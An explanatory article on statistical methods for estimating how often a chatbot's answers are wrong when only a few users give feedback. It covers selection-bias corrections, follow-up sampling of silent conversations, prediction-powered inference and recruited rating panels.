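Every row produces 80 positive and 100 negative ratings from 10,000 users, so a developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether most people were satisfied. Collecting more ratings or dividing the users into groups wouldn't help, because the same ambiguity arises in a larger sample and within each group. The developer needs separate information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond.

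### A test on simulated ratings of AI answers

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), at Cisco, tried to supply that information as a rough assumption in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. Their method uses users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to estimate what share of a chatbot's answers are good.

A program first groups the users' requests into topics by meaning. For each topic, the developer knows the number of conversations *n*, the number of ratings and the number of positive ratings. The unknown quantities are the share of good answers *q*, the response rate $r_+$ of users who got good answers, and the response rate $r_-$ of users who got bad ones. On average,

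$$\text{ratings} = n\left[q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-\right], \qquad \text{positive ratings} = n\,q\,r_+$$

These are two equations with three unknowns, which is why three different levels of satisfaction fitted the 80 and 100 ratings. The researchers add what they call operator knowledge as prior distributions, which describe how plausible each value is without the ratings. One is centred on a 7% response rate for good answers, with values from about 4% to 11% within one standard deviation. The other puts the response rate for bad answers at about 2.5 times the rate for good ones, with a range of about 1.4 to 4.6. The prior for *q* is vague. The model estimates all the topics together, so that estimates for topics with few ratings also draw on data from the others, much as in MRP. It then combines the topic estimates, weighting each by its number of conversations.

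To test the method, the researchers needed to know the quality of every answer, so they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They took 5,000 prompts with four answers each and called an answer good if it scored 7 or more, which made the true share of good answers 62.5%. They then simulated which answers would get ratings. In each topic, they drew the response rate for good answers at random between 2% and 12%, and the rate for bad answers was between 1 and 10 times as high. Every rating matched the answer's quality, and 16.7% of conversations received one.

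The table gives the estimates from each method. The intervals are the ranges that each model considered 95% likely to contain the true share.

| Method | Assumption about who responds | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that are positive | Everyone responds equally often | 26% | |
| Weighting by topic | Rates differ only between topics | 38% | |
| Two-stage model | The same, with topics borrowing from each other | 36% | 33% to 40% |
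| One pair of response rates | Good and bad answers have different rates, the same for every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Separate response rates, weak priors | Rates differ by topic and quality | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Separate response rates, informed priors | The same, plus the two operator priors | 55% | 38% to 72% |
| No topics | One share of good answers and one pair of rates | 37% | 19% to 59% |

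Weighting by topic, which here amounts to post-stratification, closed about a third of the gap between 26% and the true value. The rest of the gap came from differences within topics, which no weighting by topic can remove. The model with one pair of response rates allowed for those differences but overshot the true value by 22 points. Both this model and the two-stage model gave narrow intervals far from the true value.

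Only the model with informed priors had an interval that contained 62.5%. The interval is 34 points wide, so the developer would learn that between three-eighths and nearly three-quarters of the answers are good. In 50 repetitions of the simulated selection, the intervals always contained the true value and were typically 40 points wide, but the central estimate was too low in 45 of them.

The researchers also varied the maximum difference between the response rates for bad and good answers. The figures show how many percentage points each estimate was from the truth.

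| Bad answers' maximum response rate, relative to good ones | Share of ratings that are positive | Weighting by topic | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When good and bad answers drew ratings equally often, the informed model did worst, because its priors assumed a difference that didn't exist. Correcting for a bias that isn't there can therefore do harm. But the informed model's largest error was 13 points, compared with 43 for the uncorrected ratings. If a developer has good reason to think that dissatisfied users respond more, a rough assumption about how much more they respond is better than none.

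### How far the simulated result carries over

The priors matched the simulation unusually well. The simulation drew response rates evenly between 2% and 12%, so their average is 7%, exactly the centre of the prior. The researchers say they calibrated this default on the simulator. With real users, the developer would have to choose the centre without knowing the process that produced the ratings.

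The researchers propose reading the centre of the prior off a dashboard. In their example, 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. If the developer assumes that half of all answers are good, users respond to good answers 10% of the time and to bad ones 20% of the time, so the ratio is 2. However, putting these rates back into the equations gives a share of good answers of 5%/10%, the same 50% the developer assumed. Assuming 80% would give rates of 6.25% and 50%, a ratio of 8, and the equations would return 80%, so a prior centred this way reproduces the assumed quality.

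Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this isn't circular because the priors are wide. For any quality between 30% and 70%, the same dashboard implies a ratio between about 0.9 and 4.7, which mostly falls within one standard deviation of their prior. But if 90% of answers were good, the ratio would be 18. The live system they cite as motivation, described in an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote, is also hard to fit with the prior. Its estimated quality was 34% from the ratings and 83% after correction. If the mix of topics played no part, users would have to respond about 9.5 times as often to bad answers as to good ones to produce that correction, and the prior's central ratio of 2.5 would give only 56%.

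The procedure makes more sense for tracking changes. The researchers recommend setting the priors once and keeping them fixed when the model changes. If users' habits stay the same, a change in the estimate reflects a change in quality, even if the estimated level is wrong. But habits may change. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether a shift in the ratings of Claude came from the model or from a change in who was rating it.

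A good fit to the ratings doesn't show that a model's estimate is right either. The researchers compared the models by how well each predicted one topic's counts from those of the other topics. The informed model and the two-stage model were nearly tied, although one estimated that 55% of answers were good and the other 36%. The researchers warn against choosing a correction by its fit to the observed ratings.

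Other features of the test make real conditions harder than the simulated ones.

- The quality labels came from GPT-4, which has known biases, such as those towards certain lengths and towards its own style. The researchers therefore claim only that the method recovers GPT-4's verdicts, not people's.
- The topic program couldn't place 49% of the answers in any topic, and the researchers dropped them. The estimate wouldn't cover unusual questions, on which a chatbot may do better or worse than on common ones.
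- Nobody simulated users. A response depended only on the topic and the quality of the answer, so no group was confident or deferential, and nobody rated a hundred conversations. If deferential users got most of the wrong answers, people might respond less often to bad answers than to good ones, which the prior treats as unlikely.
- A thumbs-down always marked a bad answer and a thumbs-up a good one. In Huang's data, by contrast, users pushed back against 19.3% of the challenges that a model judged correct.

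The last of these matters most for pooled disputes, because it sets the false dispute rate to zero. If users can mistakenly complain about good answers, the 80 thumbs-up and 100 complaints also fit a service where 9,000 of 10,000 answers are good. The 1,000 users with bad answers send 50 complaints, and the 9,000 with good answers send 80 thumbs-up and 50 mistaken complaints. The equations then have more unknowns, so a developer would need another prior for the false dispute rate.

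### Modelling the decision to respond

Economists met this problem when they studied wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977), a working paper that became one of the standard treatments, describes how selection can create false patterns. Having children affects whether a woman works, so in data on working women it may appear to affect wages even if it doesn't. Similarly, a developer might conclude that phone users are happier with the answers, when in fact they just type fewer objections.

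Heckman's correction uses two equations, one for the outcome and one for whether the outcome is observed. For pushback, the outcome would be the user's verdict on an answer, and the selection equation would predict whether that user gives one. Among people who respond, the average verdict is

$$E(y_i \mid \text{observed}) = x_i\beta + \rho\,\sigma\,\lambda_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\phi(w_i\gamma)}{\Phi(w_i\gamma)}$$

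The term $x_i\beta$ is the average verdict that people with traits $x_i$ would give if all of them responded, and the rest is the distortion from selection. Some influences on users, such as annoyance, are unmeasured. The correlation between those that affect the verdict and those that affect responding is ρ, and σ is how widely verdicts vary because of unmeasured influences. The inverse Mills ratio $\lambda_i$ is calculated from the normal distribution's density φ and cumulative probability Φ, and depends on the traits $w_i$ that predict responding.

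To make the correction, the researcher estimates each person's chance of being observed, calculates λ from it, and adds λ to the outcome equation as if it were another trait. λ is about 0.8 for people with a 50% chance of responding and 2.4 for people with a 2% chance, because someone who responds when similar people rarely do probably has a strong unmeasured reason. On a five-star scale, if σ is 1 star and ρ is −0.3, the ratings from a group with a 2% response rate would average about 0.7 stars below the group's true opinion. The researcher can judge the size of the distortion from the estimated coefficient of λ. *The Heckman Sample Selection Model*, a set of university notes, points out that if ρ is zero, ordinary regression gives unbiased estimates and the selection equation is unnecessary.

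This method estimates ρ from the data, but assumptions supply the information that was missing in the problem of the 80 and 100 ratings. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992), a review of these methods, explains that the correction usually needs at least one variable that affects whether someone is observed but not the outcome. Otherwise, the estimate depends entirely on the exact shape of λ, which researchers can seldom justify.

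A developer could create such a variable by showing a more prominent feedback button to randomly chosen users. The button changes who responds but can't change whether the answer was good. Suppose 2% of 10,000 users rate an answer with the ordinary button, and 44% of those ratings are positive. Among another 10,000 users shown the prominent button, 10% rate it, and 60% of those ratings are positive. The prominent button adds about 800 raters, of whom 64% are satisfied, which is evidence that users who need more prompting to respond are more satisfied than those who don't. But 90% of the users shown the prominent button still haven't responded, and any estimate for them depends on how the researcher extends the trend.

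Heckman's method extends it by assuming that the unmeasured influences follow a normal distribution. Winship and Mare report research on a simpler case, estimating an average, in which wrongly assuming a normal distribution caused substantial bias in almost every case when less than half the sample was complete. Sometimes the corrected figure was worse than the plain average. Pushback data contain verdicts from a few percent of users, so a corrected figure would depend on the assumption much more than it did there. In evaluations of job-training programmes, the corrected estimates came closer to the results of randomised experiments than ordinary regression did, but they often still differed substantially from those results and changed with the variables that researchers chose for the selection equation. Winship and Mare advise researchers to state their assumptions and report results from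 several methods. A developer who did this with the 80 and 100 ratings would report a range.

### Learning the response rates from a random sample

Research on recommender systems offers the strongest evidence that reweighting can work when people choose what to rate, and shows what reweighting requires. Schnabel and colleagues started with a simulation based on 1,683 films and 944 users. They knew every user's opinion of every film and made users more likely to rate films they liked. They then compared two sets of predicted ratings. One set predicted five stars for some films that users would give one star, and the other predicted five stars for an equal number of films that users would give four stars.

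| Average error of the predictions, in stars | One-star films predicted as five | Four-star films predicted as five |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings (the truth) | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Only the ratings that users volunteered | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Volunteered ratings, weighted | 0.102 | 0.026 |

The much worse predictions looked far better when judged by the volunteered ratings, because few people rate films they hate. This is the same kind of reversal as between answers A and B. Weighting corrected it even though users had rated only 5% of the films, but the researchers had the exact weights because they had set the response probabilities themselves.

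With real users, the probabilities depend on the ratings, and the ratings are missing. Schnabel and colleagues solved this with a formula that needs a small random sample:

$$P(\text{responds} \mid \text{verdict}) = \frac{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{responds}) \times P(\text{responds})}{P(\text{verdict})}$$

The volunteered ratings supply both terms in the numerator. The random sample supplies the denominator, the share of all users or items with that verdict. In the example with 80 positive and 100 negative ratings, 44.4% of the ratings are positive and 1.8% of users respond. If a random sample showed that 80% of users were satisfied, the response rate would be 44.4% × 1.8% / 80%, or 1%, for satisfied users and 5% for dissatisfied ones. Only the middle row of the earlier table would fit that result.

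The researchers tested this on more than 300,000 ratings that 15,400 Yahoo users had given to songs of their own choosing. Yahoo had also asked 5,400 users to rate 10 songs picked at random. The researchers used 5% of those random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the response probabilities, then trained a program with the resulting weights to predict the rest. Its mean squared error was 0.99, compared with 1.89 for the same program without weights. In another test, 290 people shopped for a coat in a simulated online store and rated both coats they had looked at and coats picked at random. This time the researchers estimated the probabilities from observable traits such as age, gender and type of coat, without a random sample. Weighting reduced the error by only 9%, from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that the random sample made the difference.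 But it fits the argument that observable traits miss whatever part of the selection depends on the verdict.

A developer with a random sample can estimate overall satisfaction without the volunteered ratings. The volunteered ratings become useful for finer questions, such as which of 500 topics users like least, when the sample has too few cases from each topic. Using them this way works only if response rates are similar across topics. Schnabel and colleagues' formula uses one rate for each verdict, regardless of user or song, but an objection to a broken link and an objection to a wrong tax date probably have very different chances of being recorded.

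For factual answers, a random sample of users' opinions wouldn't be enough, because most first-time filers would approve of an answer with the wrong tax deadline. Somebody has to look up the correct deadline before the formula can give weights for correct and incorrect answers.

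## Correcting by sampling silent conversations

A developer can pick some silent conversations at random and find out what happened in them, rather than guess why the users stayed silent. The developer can ask the users what they thought of the answer, or have someone who knows the subject check whether it was right. Asking users gives only their opinions, so measuring an error rate requires the check.

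Suppose the developer picks 200 silent users, 10 of whom got a wrong answer. If the five kinds of silent user occur in the same invented proportions as before, about 3 of those 10 would admit to a doubt when asked, and 10 or 11 of the 190 who got a right answer would too. The developer would collect roughly 13 doubts, most of them mistaken, and would miss about 7 of the 10 errors because the users hadn't noticed them.

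Asking users is better when the developer wants to know what they thought, such as whether an explanation was too long or a recipe appealed. It can also reveal things a log doesn't contain, such as whether the user went to the tax office's website afterwards.

A developer can have an expert find the errors in a set of conversations, then ask the users in those conversations whether they had noticed them. This separates two factors in the reporting rate, how often users notice an error and how often they mention one they noticed. It takes a large sample, because if 3 of 10 users had noticed, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

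### Following up a sample of the silent

Survey researchers have followed up samples of non-respondents since at least 1946, when Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published a method for postal surveys. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* (Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers post the questionnaires, wait, and then send interviewers to a random sample of the people who haven't replied. Each person in that sample represents many others who didn't reply, so their answers get a larger weight. If everyone in the follow-up sample answers, the combined estimate is unbiased, whatever people's reasons for not replying to the first questionnaire.

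For pushback, the disputed conversations are like the returned questionnaires. Suppose a developer has 10,000 conversations, of which users disputed 300. Experts check all 300 and confirm 210 errors. They also check a random 200 of the 9,700 silent conversations and find 10 errors. The estimated number of errors is

$$210 + \frac{9{,}700}{200} \times 10 = 210 + 485 = 695$$

About 70% of the errors (485 of 695) are in conversations where nobody objected. The 210 confirmed errors are an exact count, so the uncertainty comes from the silent sample. Its standard error is

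$$9{,}700 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 150$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 400 to 990 errors. That is wide, but even its low end is nearly twice the number found through disputes.

The same checks also give the two rates that couldn't be calculated from dispute counts alone. The reporting rate is 210 disputes out of 695 wrong answers, or 30%. The false dispute rate is 90 mistaken disputes out of about 9,305 correct answers, or 1%. In this invented case, a dispute has a likelihood ratio of about 31, far above the 1.2 to 1.9 from Huang's data. A developer checking real conversations would probably find a lower ratio, but could measure it instead of assuming it.

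Checking logged conversations avoids the main weakness of the original method, which assumes that everyone in the follow-up sample responds. Neusy and her co-authors call this assumption unrealistic today because people and businesses are increasingly reluctant to answer surveys. A developer can check a logged conversation without a reply from the user, but needs to wait before drawing the sample because some users may dispute an answer days later. Neusy and her co-authors give the same advice for postal surveys, where late replies make an unbiased estimate difficult.

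Checking every dispute is an inefficient way to estimate the total number of errors. The developer in the example checked all 300 disputes and 200 silent conversations, which gave a standard error of 150. Checking a random 500 of all 10,000 conversations would have given about 114, and checking 30 disputes and 470 silent conversations would have given about 101. Checking all the disputes makes sense when the goal is to find specific errors to fix, because a check finds an error in 70% of disputes and 5% of silent conversations.

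Sampling can also reveal which answers to worry about. In the earlier example, the correct answer A drew more disputes than the wrong answer B, and each had 10,000 readers. If a developer picked five silent conversations at random from the two groups combined, there would be a 97% chance that at least one contained answer B. A real service gives thousands of different answers, so five checks would rarely be enough. But errors appear in a random sample in proportion to how many people saw them, whether those people were confident or deferential.

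### A real follow-up

*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) used the 1946 method on a survey of nurses. The researchers wrote to about 100,000 nurses in California, of whom 27% replied, and 65,000 in Pennsylvania, of whom 39% replied. They then drew a random sample of 1,300 nonrespondents, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91%.

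In California, 6.0% of the roughly 28,000 nurses who replied at first were men, compared with 10.6% of about 525 who replied to the follow-up. The combined estimate was 9.4%. Smith calculated that the combined estimate's total error, counting both bias and chance, was less than a third of that of the estimate from the 28,000 replies alone.

On other questions, the follow-up made the estimate worse. The two groups of California nurses gave their hospitals the same average rating, 2.18 on a four-point scale. The first survey had no bias to remove, so the small second sample only added random error, and the combined estimate's total error was more than four times as large. Because the groups differed in sex, race and national origin, a researcher who saw only those traits could easily have expected a bias. Smith points out that nobody could have known which questions had a bias without doing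 the follow-up.

Large surveys also use follow-up samples to save money. According to NORC, an American research organisation, the Census Bureau mails questionnaires for its American Community Survey, telephones households that haven't replied, and then follows up with only a sample of those it still hasn't reached.

### Checking more of the suspect conversations

The developer can reduce the standard error without doing more checks by concentrating them on the conversations most likely to contain errors. Suppose a program sorts the 9,700 silent conversations into 1,000 that look suspect, perhaps because the answer gives a date or a legal rule, and 8,700 that don't. Unknown to the developer, 400 of the suspect answers and 85 of the others are wrong. The table shows the standard error for different ways of dividing the 200 checks between the two groups.

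| Checks on suspect conversations | Checks on the others | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping, 200 at random | | 150 |
| 21 | 179 | 125 |
| 80 | 120 | 95 |
| 180 | 20 | 195 |
| 200 | 0 | No valid figure |

Without grouping, the developer would need about 490 random checks to get a standard error of 95. The best way to divide checks among groups is in proportion to each group's size multiplied by how much its answers vary in correctness. A group in which nearly every answer is right needs fewer checks for its size than a group in which many are wrong. But the unsuspicious group is so large that 20 checks are too few, since a single error found there would count as 435 errors in the estimate.

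Every silent conversation needs a known chance of selection above zero. With 80 checks on suspect conversations and 120 on the others, each suspect conversation has an 8% chance of selection, so an error found there counts as 12.5 errors. Each of the others has a 1.4% chance, so an error found there counts as 72.5. The 200 checks would find about 33 errors. Without the weights, a developer would conclude that about 1,600 silent conversations contained errors, more than three times the true 485. If staff picked whatever looked interesting, nobody could calculate the weights. If the unsuspicious conversations had no chance of selection, the estimate would leave out their 85 errors, and nothing in the data would show that they were missing.

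These are inverse-probability weights, and they are correct by design because the developer sets each conversation's chance of being sampled before drawing the sample, instead of estimating it.

Checking all the disputes and some of the silent conversations is similar to how business surveys choose companies. They usually include every large company, because a few large companies account for much of the economy, and draw a random sample of the small ones.

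### Combining a model's judgements with expert checks

A language model can judge all 9,700 silent conversations at little cost, but its judgements may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use such judgements without relying on them. The method takes the model's average over all cases and corrects it by the average error that the model makes on a small sample with trusted labels:

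$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f(x_j) - y_j\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model's judgement (1 if it labels an answer wrong, 0 if not), and $y_j$ is the expert's verdict on case *j*. The first sum covers the *N* cases that only the model has judged, and the second covers the *n* cases that experts have also checked. The researchers call the second term the rectifier and note that the formula is the same as the difference estimator, which survey researchers already used.

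Suppose the model flags 660 of the 9,700 silent answers, or 6.8%. In a random sample of 200, it flags 14 but experts find only 10 errors, so it overcounts by 2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 6.8% gives a corrected share of 4.8%, or about 466 errors. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, as long as the experts are right and the 200 answers are a random sample of the 9,700.

A mediocre model can still make the estimate less precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's judgements by a number λ in both terms. At λ = 0, the estimate doesn't use the model, and at λ = 1, it is the formula above. With a suitable λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the expert checks alone. The table shows the results of both versions for the 200 checks and 485 silent errors, using two invented models.

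| Model | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 150 | 150 |
| Flags 60% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones | 165 | 131 |
| Flags 80% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones | 96 | 91 |

When only 5% of answers are wrong, a false alarm rate of 4% produces nearly as many false alarms as there are errors, and correcting for them makes the estimate less precise. The stronger model helps about as much as the best division of the checks did.

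The labelled sample should come from the silent conversations, because theirs is the error rate the developer is estimating. Using the 300 disputes that experts have already checked would save money, but disputed conversations are a different population. Suppose the model flagged 80% of the disputed answers, when only 70% were wrong. Subtracting that 10-point overcount from the 6.8% it flagged among the silent conversations would give an error rate of −3.2%, which is impossible. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of mismatch between the labelled and unlabelled cases, but a developer would have to know how the two sets differ.

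Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, go further by letting the model decide which cases experts should check. Experts are more likely to check the cases the model is least sure about, and the estimate relies on the model where it is confident:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) + \left(y_i - f(x_i)\right)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(x_i)}\right)$$

In this formula, *n* is the total number of cases, $\pi(x_i)$ is the chance that experts check case *i*, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if they do and 0 if not. The ratio $\xi_i/\pi(x_i)$ averages 1 over many draws, so the model's errors cancel out on average. If experts are equally likely to check every case, the formula becomes the one used in prediction-powered inference.

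When a model gives a probability *p* that an answer is wrong, Zrnic and Candès measure its uncertainty as twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This is 1 for an even guess and close to 0 for a confident verdict. They show that the ideal rule would choose cases in proportion to the size of the model's expected error, but that size can't be known in advance, so they use the uncertainty instead. In experiments on public opinion, census and protein data, their method sometimes needed over 80% fewer labels than random sampling without a model.

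The estimate can be far off when the model is confident but wrong. Suppose the developer can afford 200 checks and the model's average uncertainty is 0.1. An answer that the model considers equally likely to be right or wrong has a 21% chance of being checked. An answer that it gives a 0.1% chance of being wrong has an uncertainty of 0.002 and a 0.04% chance of being checked. If experts check that answer and find an error, it counts as 2,425 errors, when the true number of silent errors is 485. If they don't check it, the estimate assumes the answer is right.

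Zrnic and Candès deal with this by mixing the rule with plain random sampling. If half of each answer's chance of being sampled came from the random rule, the confident mistake would have a chance of about 1% and would count as 95 errors if sampled. An even mix is the default in the version of their method that updates the model as labels arrive.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that the method can still give very noisy estimates when the model's uncertainty scores are poor. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) also describes the method as brittle and proposes using the data to learn the rule for choosing cases. Ma and Candès tested their version on medical images, social science data and proteins, so it is unclear how well it would find errors in chatbot answers.

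### Simulated users

A developer could also ask a language model to play the silent user and say whether that user would have objected. Unlike real users, the main simulator in Huang's study reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. The table shows how often the simulator disputed answers that a separate model had judged right or wrong.

| What the assistant did | Assistant judged right | Assistant judged wrong |
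|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's position | 21.1% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 16.2% | 58.1% |

Relying on the simulator would lead developers to underestimate how many errors go unreported. Suppose 1,000 users reply after the assistant has endorsed a mistaken belief. At the real rate of 12.2%, about 122 would object. A developer who used the simulator's rate of 58% would conclude that those 122 objections came from about 210 errors and would miss the other 790.

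The simulator's disputes could still be an easy-to-get sign that an answer is wrong. Their likelihood ratio is about 3.6 after an endorsement, compared with 1.7 for real users' disputes, and 2.3 after a challenge, compared with 1.2. But the model that judged correctness came from the same family as the simulator, so the two may make the same mistakes. When Huang had a model from a different company judge 144 challenges, the simulator's ratio fell to 1.9, the same as for real users. It objected about twice as often as people did on those cases but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

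Huang tried two ways of making the simulator behave more like a person. Showing it examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but it still disputed challenges and endorsements about equally often. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown lowered its disputes of wrongly endorsed beliefs from 57% to 41%, still far above the real rate, and hardly changed its disputes of wrong challenges (54% and 52%). The simulator's disputes can't replace the users' missing opinions, but they can safely serve as the predictions in prediction-powered inference, where a random sample of expert checks corrects them.

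### Errors that automated judges miss

Automated judges also have trouble with some of the errors that users are best placed to report. In 2026 experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases in which a model fixed a faulty answer with user feedback but not without it. A stronger model, acting as judge, then compared the two revisions without knowing which was which. It should have preferred the one that fixed the problem.

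| Source of the faulty answers | Model that revised them | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 215 | 34% |
| Real conversations | Small | 274 | 54% |

The judge could generally detect errors. When it compared an original answer with a version containing a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did worse on errors that a model of nearly its own ability couldn't fix alone. To test this explanation, the researchers had the large model judge pairs of revisions written by the small one. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

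The figures for real conversations are less reliable because they depend on the automatic check that agreed poorly with a human. The judge could also call a tie, which counted as a failure. Comparing two revisions is also a different task from deciding whether one answer is wrong, so the percentages don't measure what share of errors a judge would miss in a log.

Still, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about using a model to choose which conversations to check. If the tax office moved the deadline after the judge's training data ended, the judge would probably accept 31 January with complete confidence. Active sampling would then rarely send the answer to an expert, unless part of the sample was random. Correcting for the judge's average error rate wouldn't show which kinds of answer it gets wrong, either. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which studies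 how to correct automated judges with limited human labels, lists error rates that vary with the type or difficulty of the case as future work.

### Recruited panels

Researchers can also pay a chosen group of people to use the chatbot and rate every answer, so that nobody is silent. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through a website for paid research. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and their views on AI. Of these, 1,396 held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. In each conversation, they rated up to four models' replies to their opening message on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

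The researchers matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity, but the panel as a whole still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Everyone spoke English and had volunteered for paid online tasks.

The rankings depended on who was on the panel. Compared with the overall ranking of the 21 models, one model fell four places when the researchers counted only American participants, another fell seven places among Asian participants, and a third rose seven places among African participants. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in this panel than in the volunteered votes on Chatbot Arena. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could be because the participants were more diverse, had different incentives, or talked about values and controversies rather than coding, so the gap can't be attributed to selection alone.

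A panel collects ratings from people who would otherwise stay silent, but its members can still miss errors. A developer could estimate how often each group notices errors by showing a panel answers that experts have already checked and counting how many of the wrong ones each group marks down. Because everyone has to give a rating, the result would mostly measure noticing, without the reluctance to speak up that lowers the reporting rate in ordinary chats.

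### Limits on asking and checking

Asking silent users brings back the problem of non-response on a smaller scale. If 91% of the people asked reply, as in Smith's follow-up, and a tenth of those who reply are dissatisfied, the share of dissatisfied people in the whole sample is between 9% and 18%. If only 30% reply, the range is 3% to 73%.

The best protection is a high response rate. In simulations with real business data, Neusy and her co-authors got the best estimates from a follow-up sample small enough for the budget to cover repeated calls to everyone in it. A larger sample with fewer calls to each person did worse. *survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* recommends a short questionnaire with a few key questions. Most chatbot users will have little patience for more than one question.

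Asking users about an answer can itself create an objection. Someone who reads "Was the date in this answer correct?" may begin to doubt a date they had been happy with. In PRISM, the instructions strongly affected what people wrote. Participants asked to raise something controversial talked more about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while those with a free choice talked more about recipes and travel. A developer can measure the effect by putting the same question to users who received answers that experts have confirmed. Any objections to those answers are mistaken, and if they are much more common than unprompted objections to correct answers, the question is probably producing some of them.

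Frequent questions would also annoy people, and some might leave. With 200 questions for 9,700 conversations, someone who has 100 conversations a month would get about two. The developer could limit each person to one question a month, but then each of a heavy user's conversations would be less likely to be selected, and the weights would have to account for that.

Checking doesn't interrupt anyone, but strangers read private conversations. Somebody who disputes an answer may expect the company to look at it, but somebody who asks about an illness and leaves has given no sign of expecting that. Kirk and colleagues warn of privacy risks even though they obtained informed consent, removed names and had approval from an ethics board. If the developer checks only the conversations of users who agree, the random sample represents only those users. People who refuse may ask about more sensitive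 subjects, on which the chatbot could be more or less accurate.

Expert time is the main constraint. If a check takes 15 minutes, 200 checks take 50 hours. Halving the standard error of 150 would take 800 checks, or 200 hours. The experts also need to know the subject. In the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya et al., one of the two annotators was a specialist in code and mathematics, but the pair had to set aside 16 of 110 planted-error cases because they didn't know the field well enough. The annotators also found comparing two long answers so hard that the researchers gave up on human checks of the judge's preferences.

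Cases that experts can't judge are another form of non-response. Suppose that, in the sample of 200 silent conversations, experts find 10 errors and can't judge 20 of the answers. The estimate stays at 485 silent errors if all 20 are right, but rises to 1,455 if all 20 are wrong. Leaving these cases out would be risky because experts probably struggle most with difficult subjects, where the chatbot may also make more mistakes.

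Errors are harder to count when they are rare. If 0.5% of silent answers were wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain one error on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. A developer who found none could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of silent answers were wrong, which allows for up to 145 errors in the 9,700 silent conversations.
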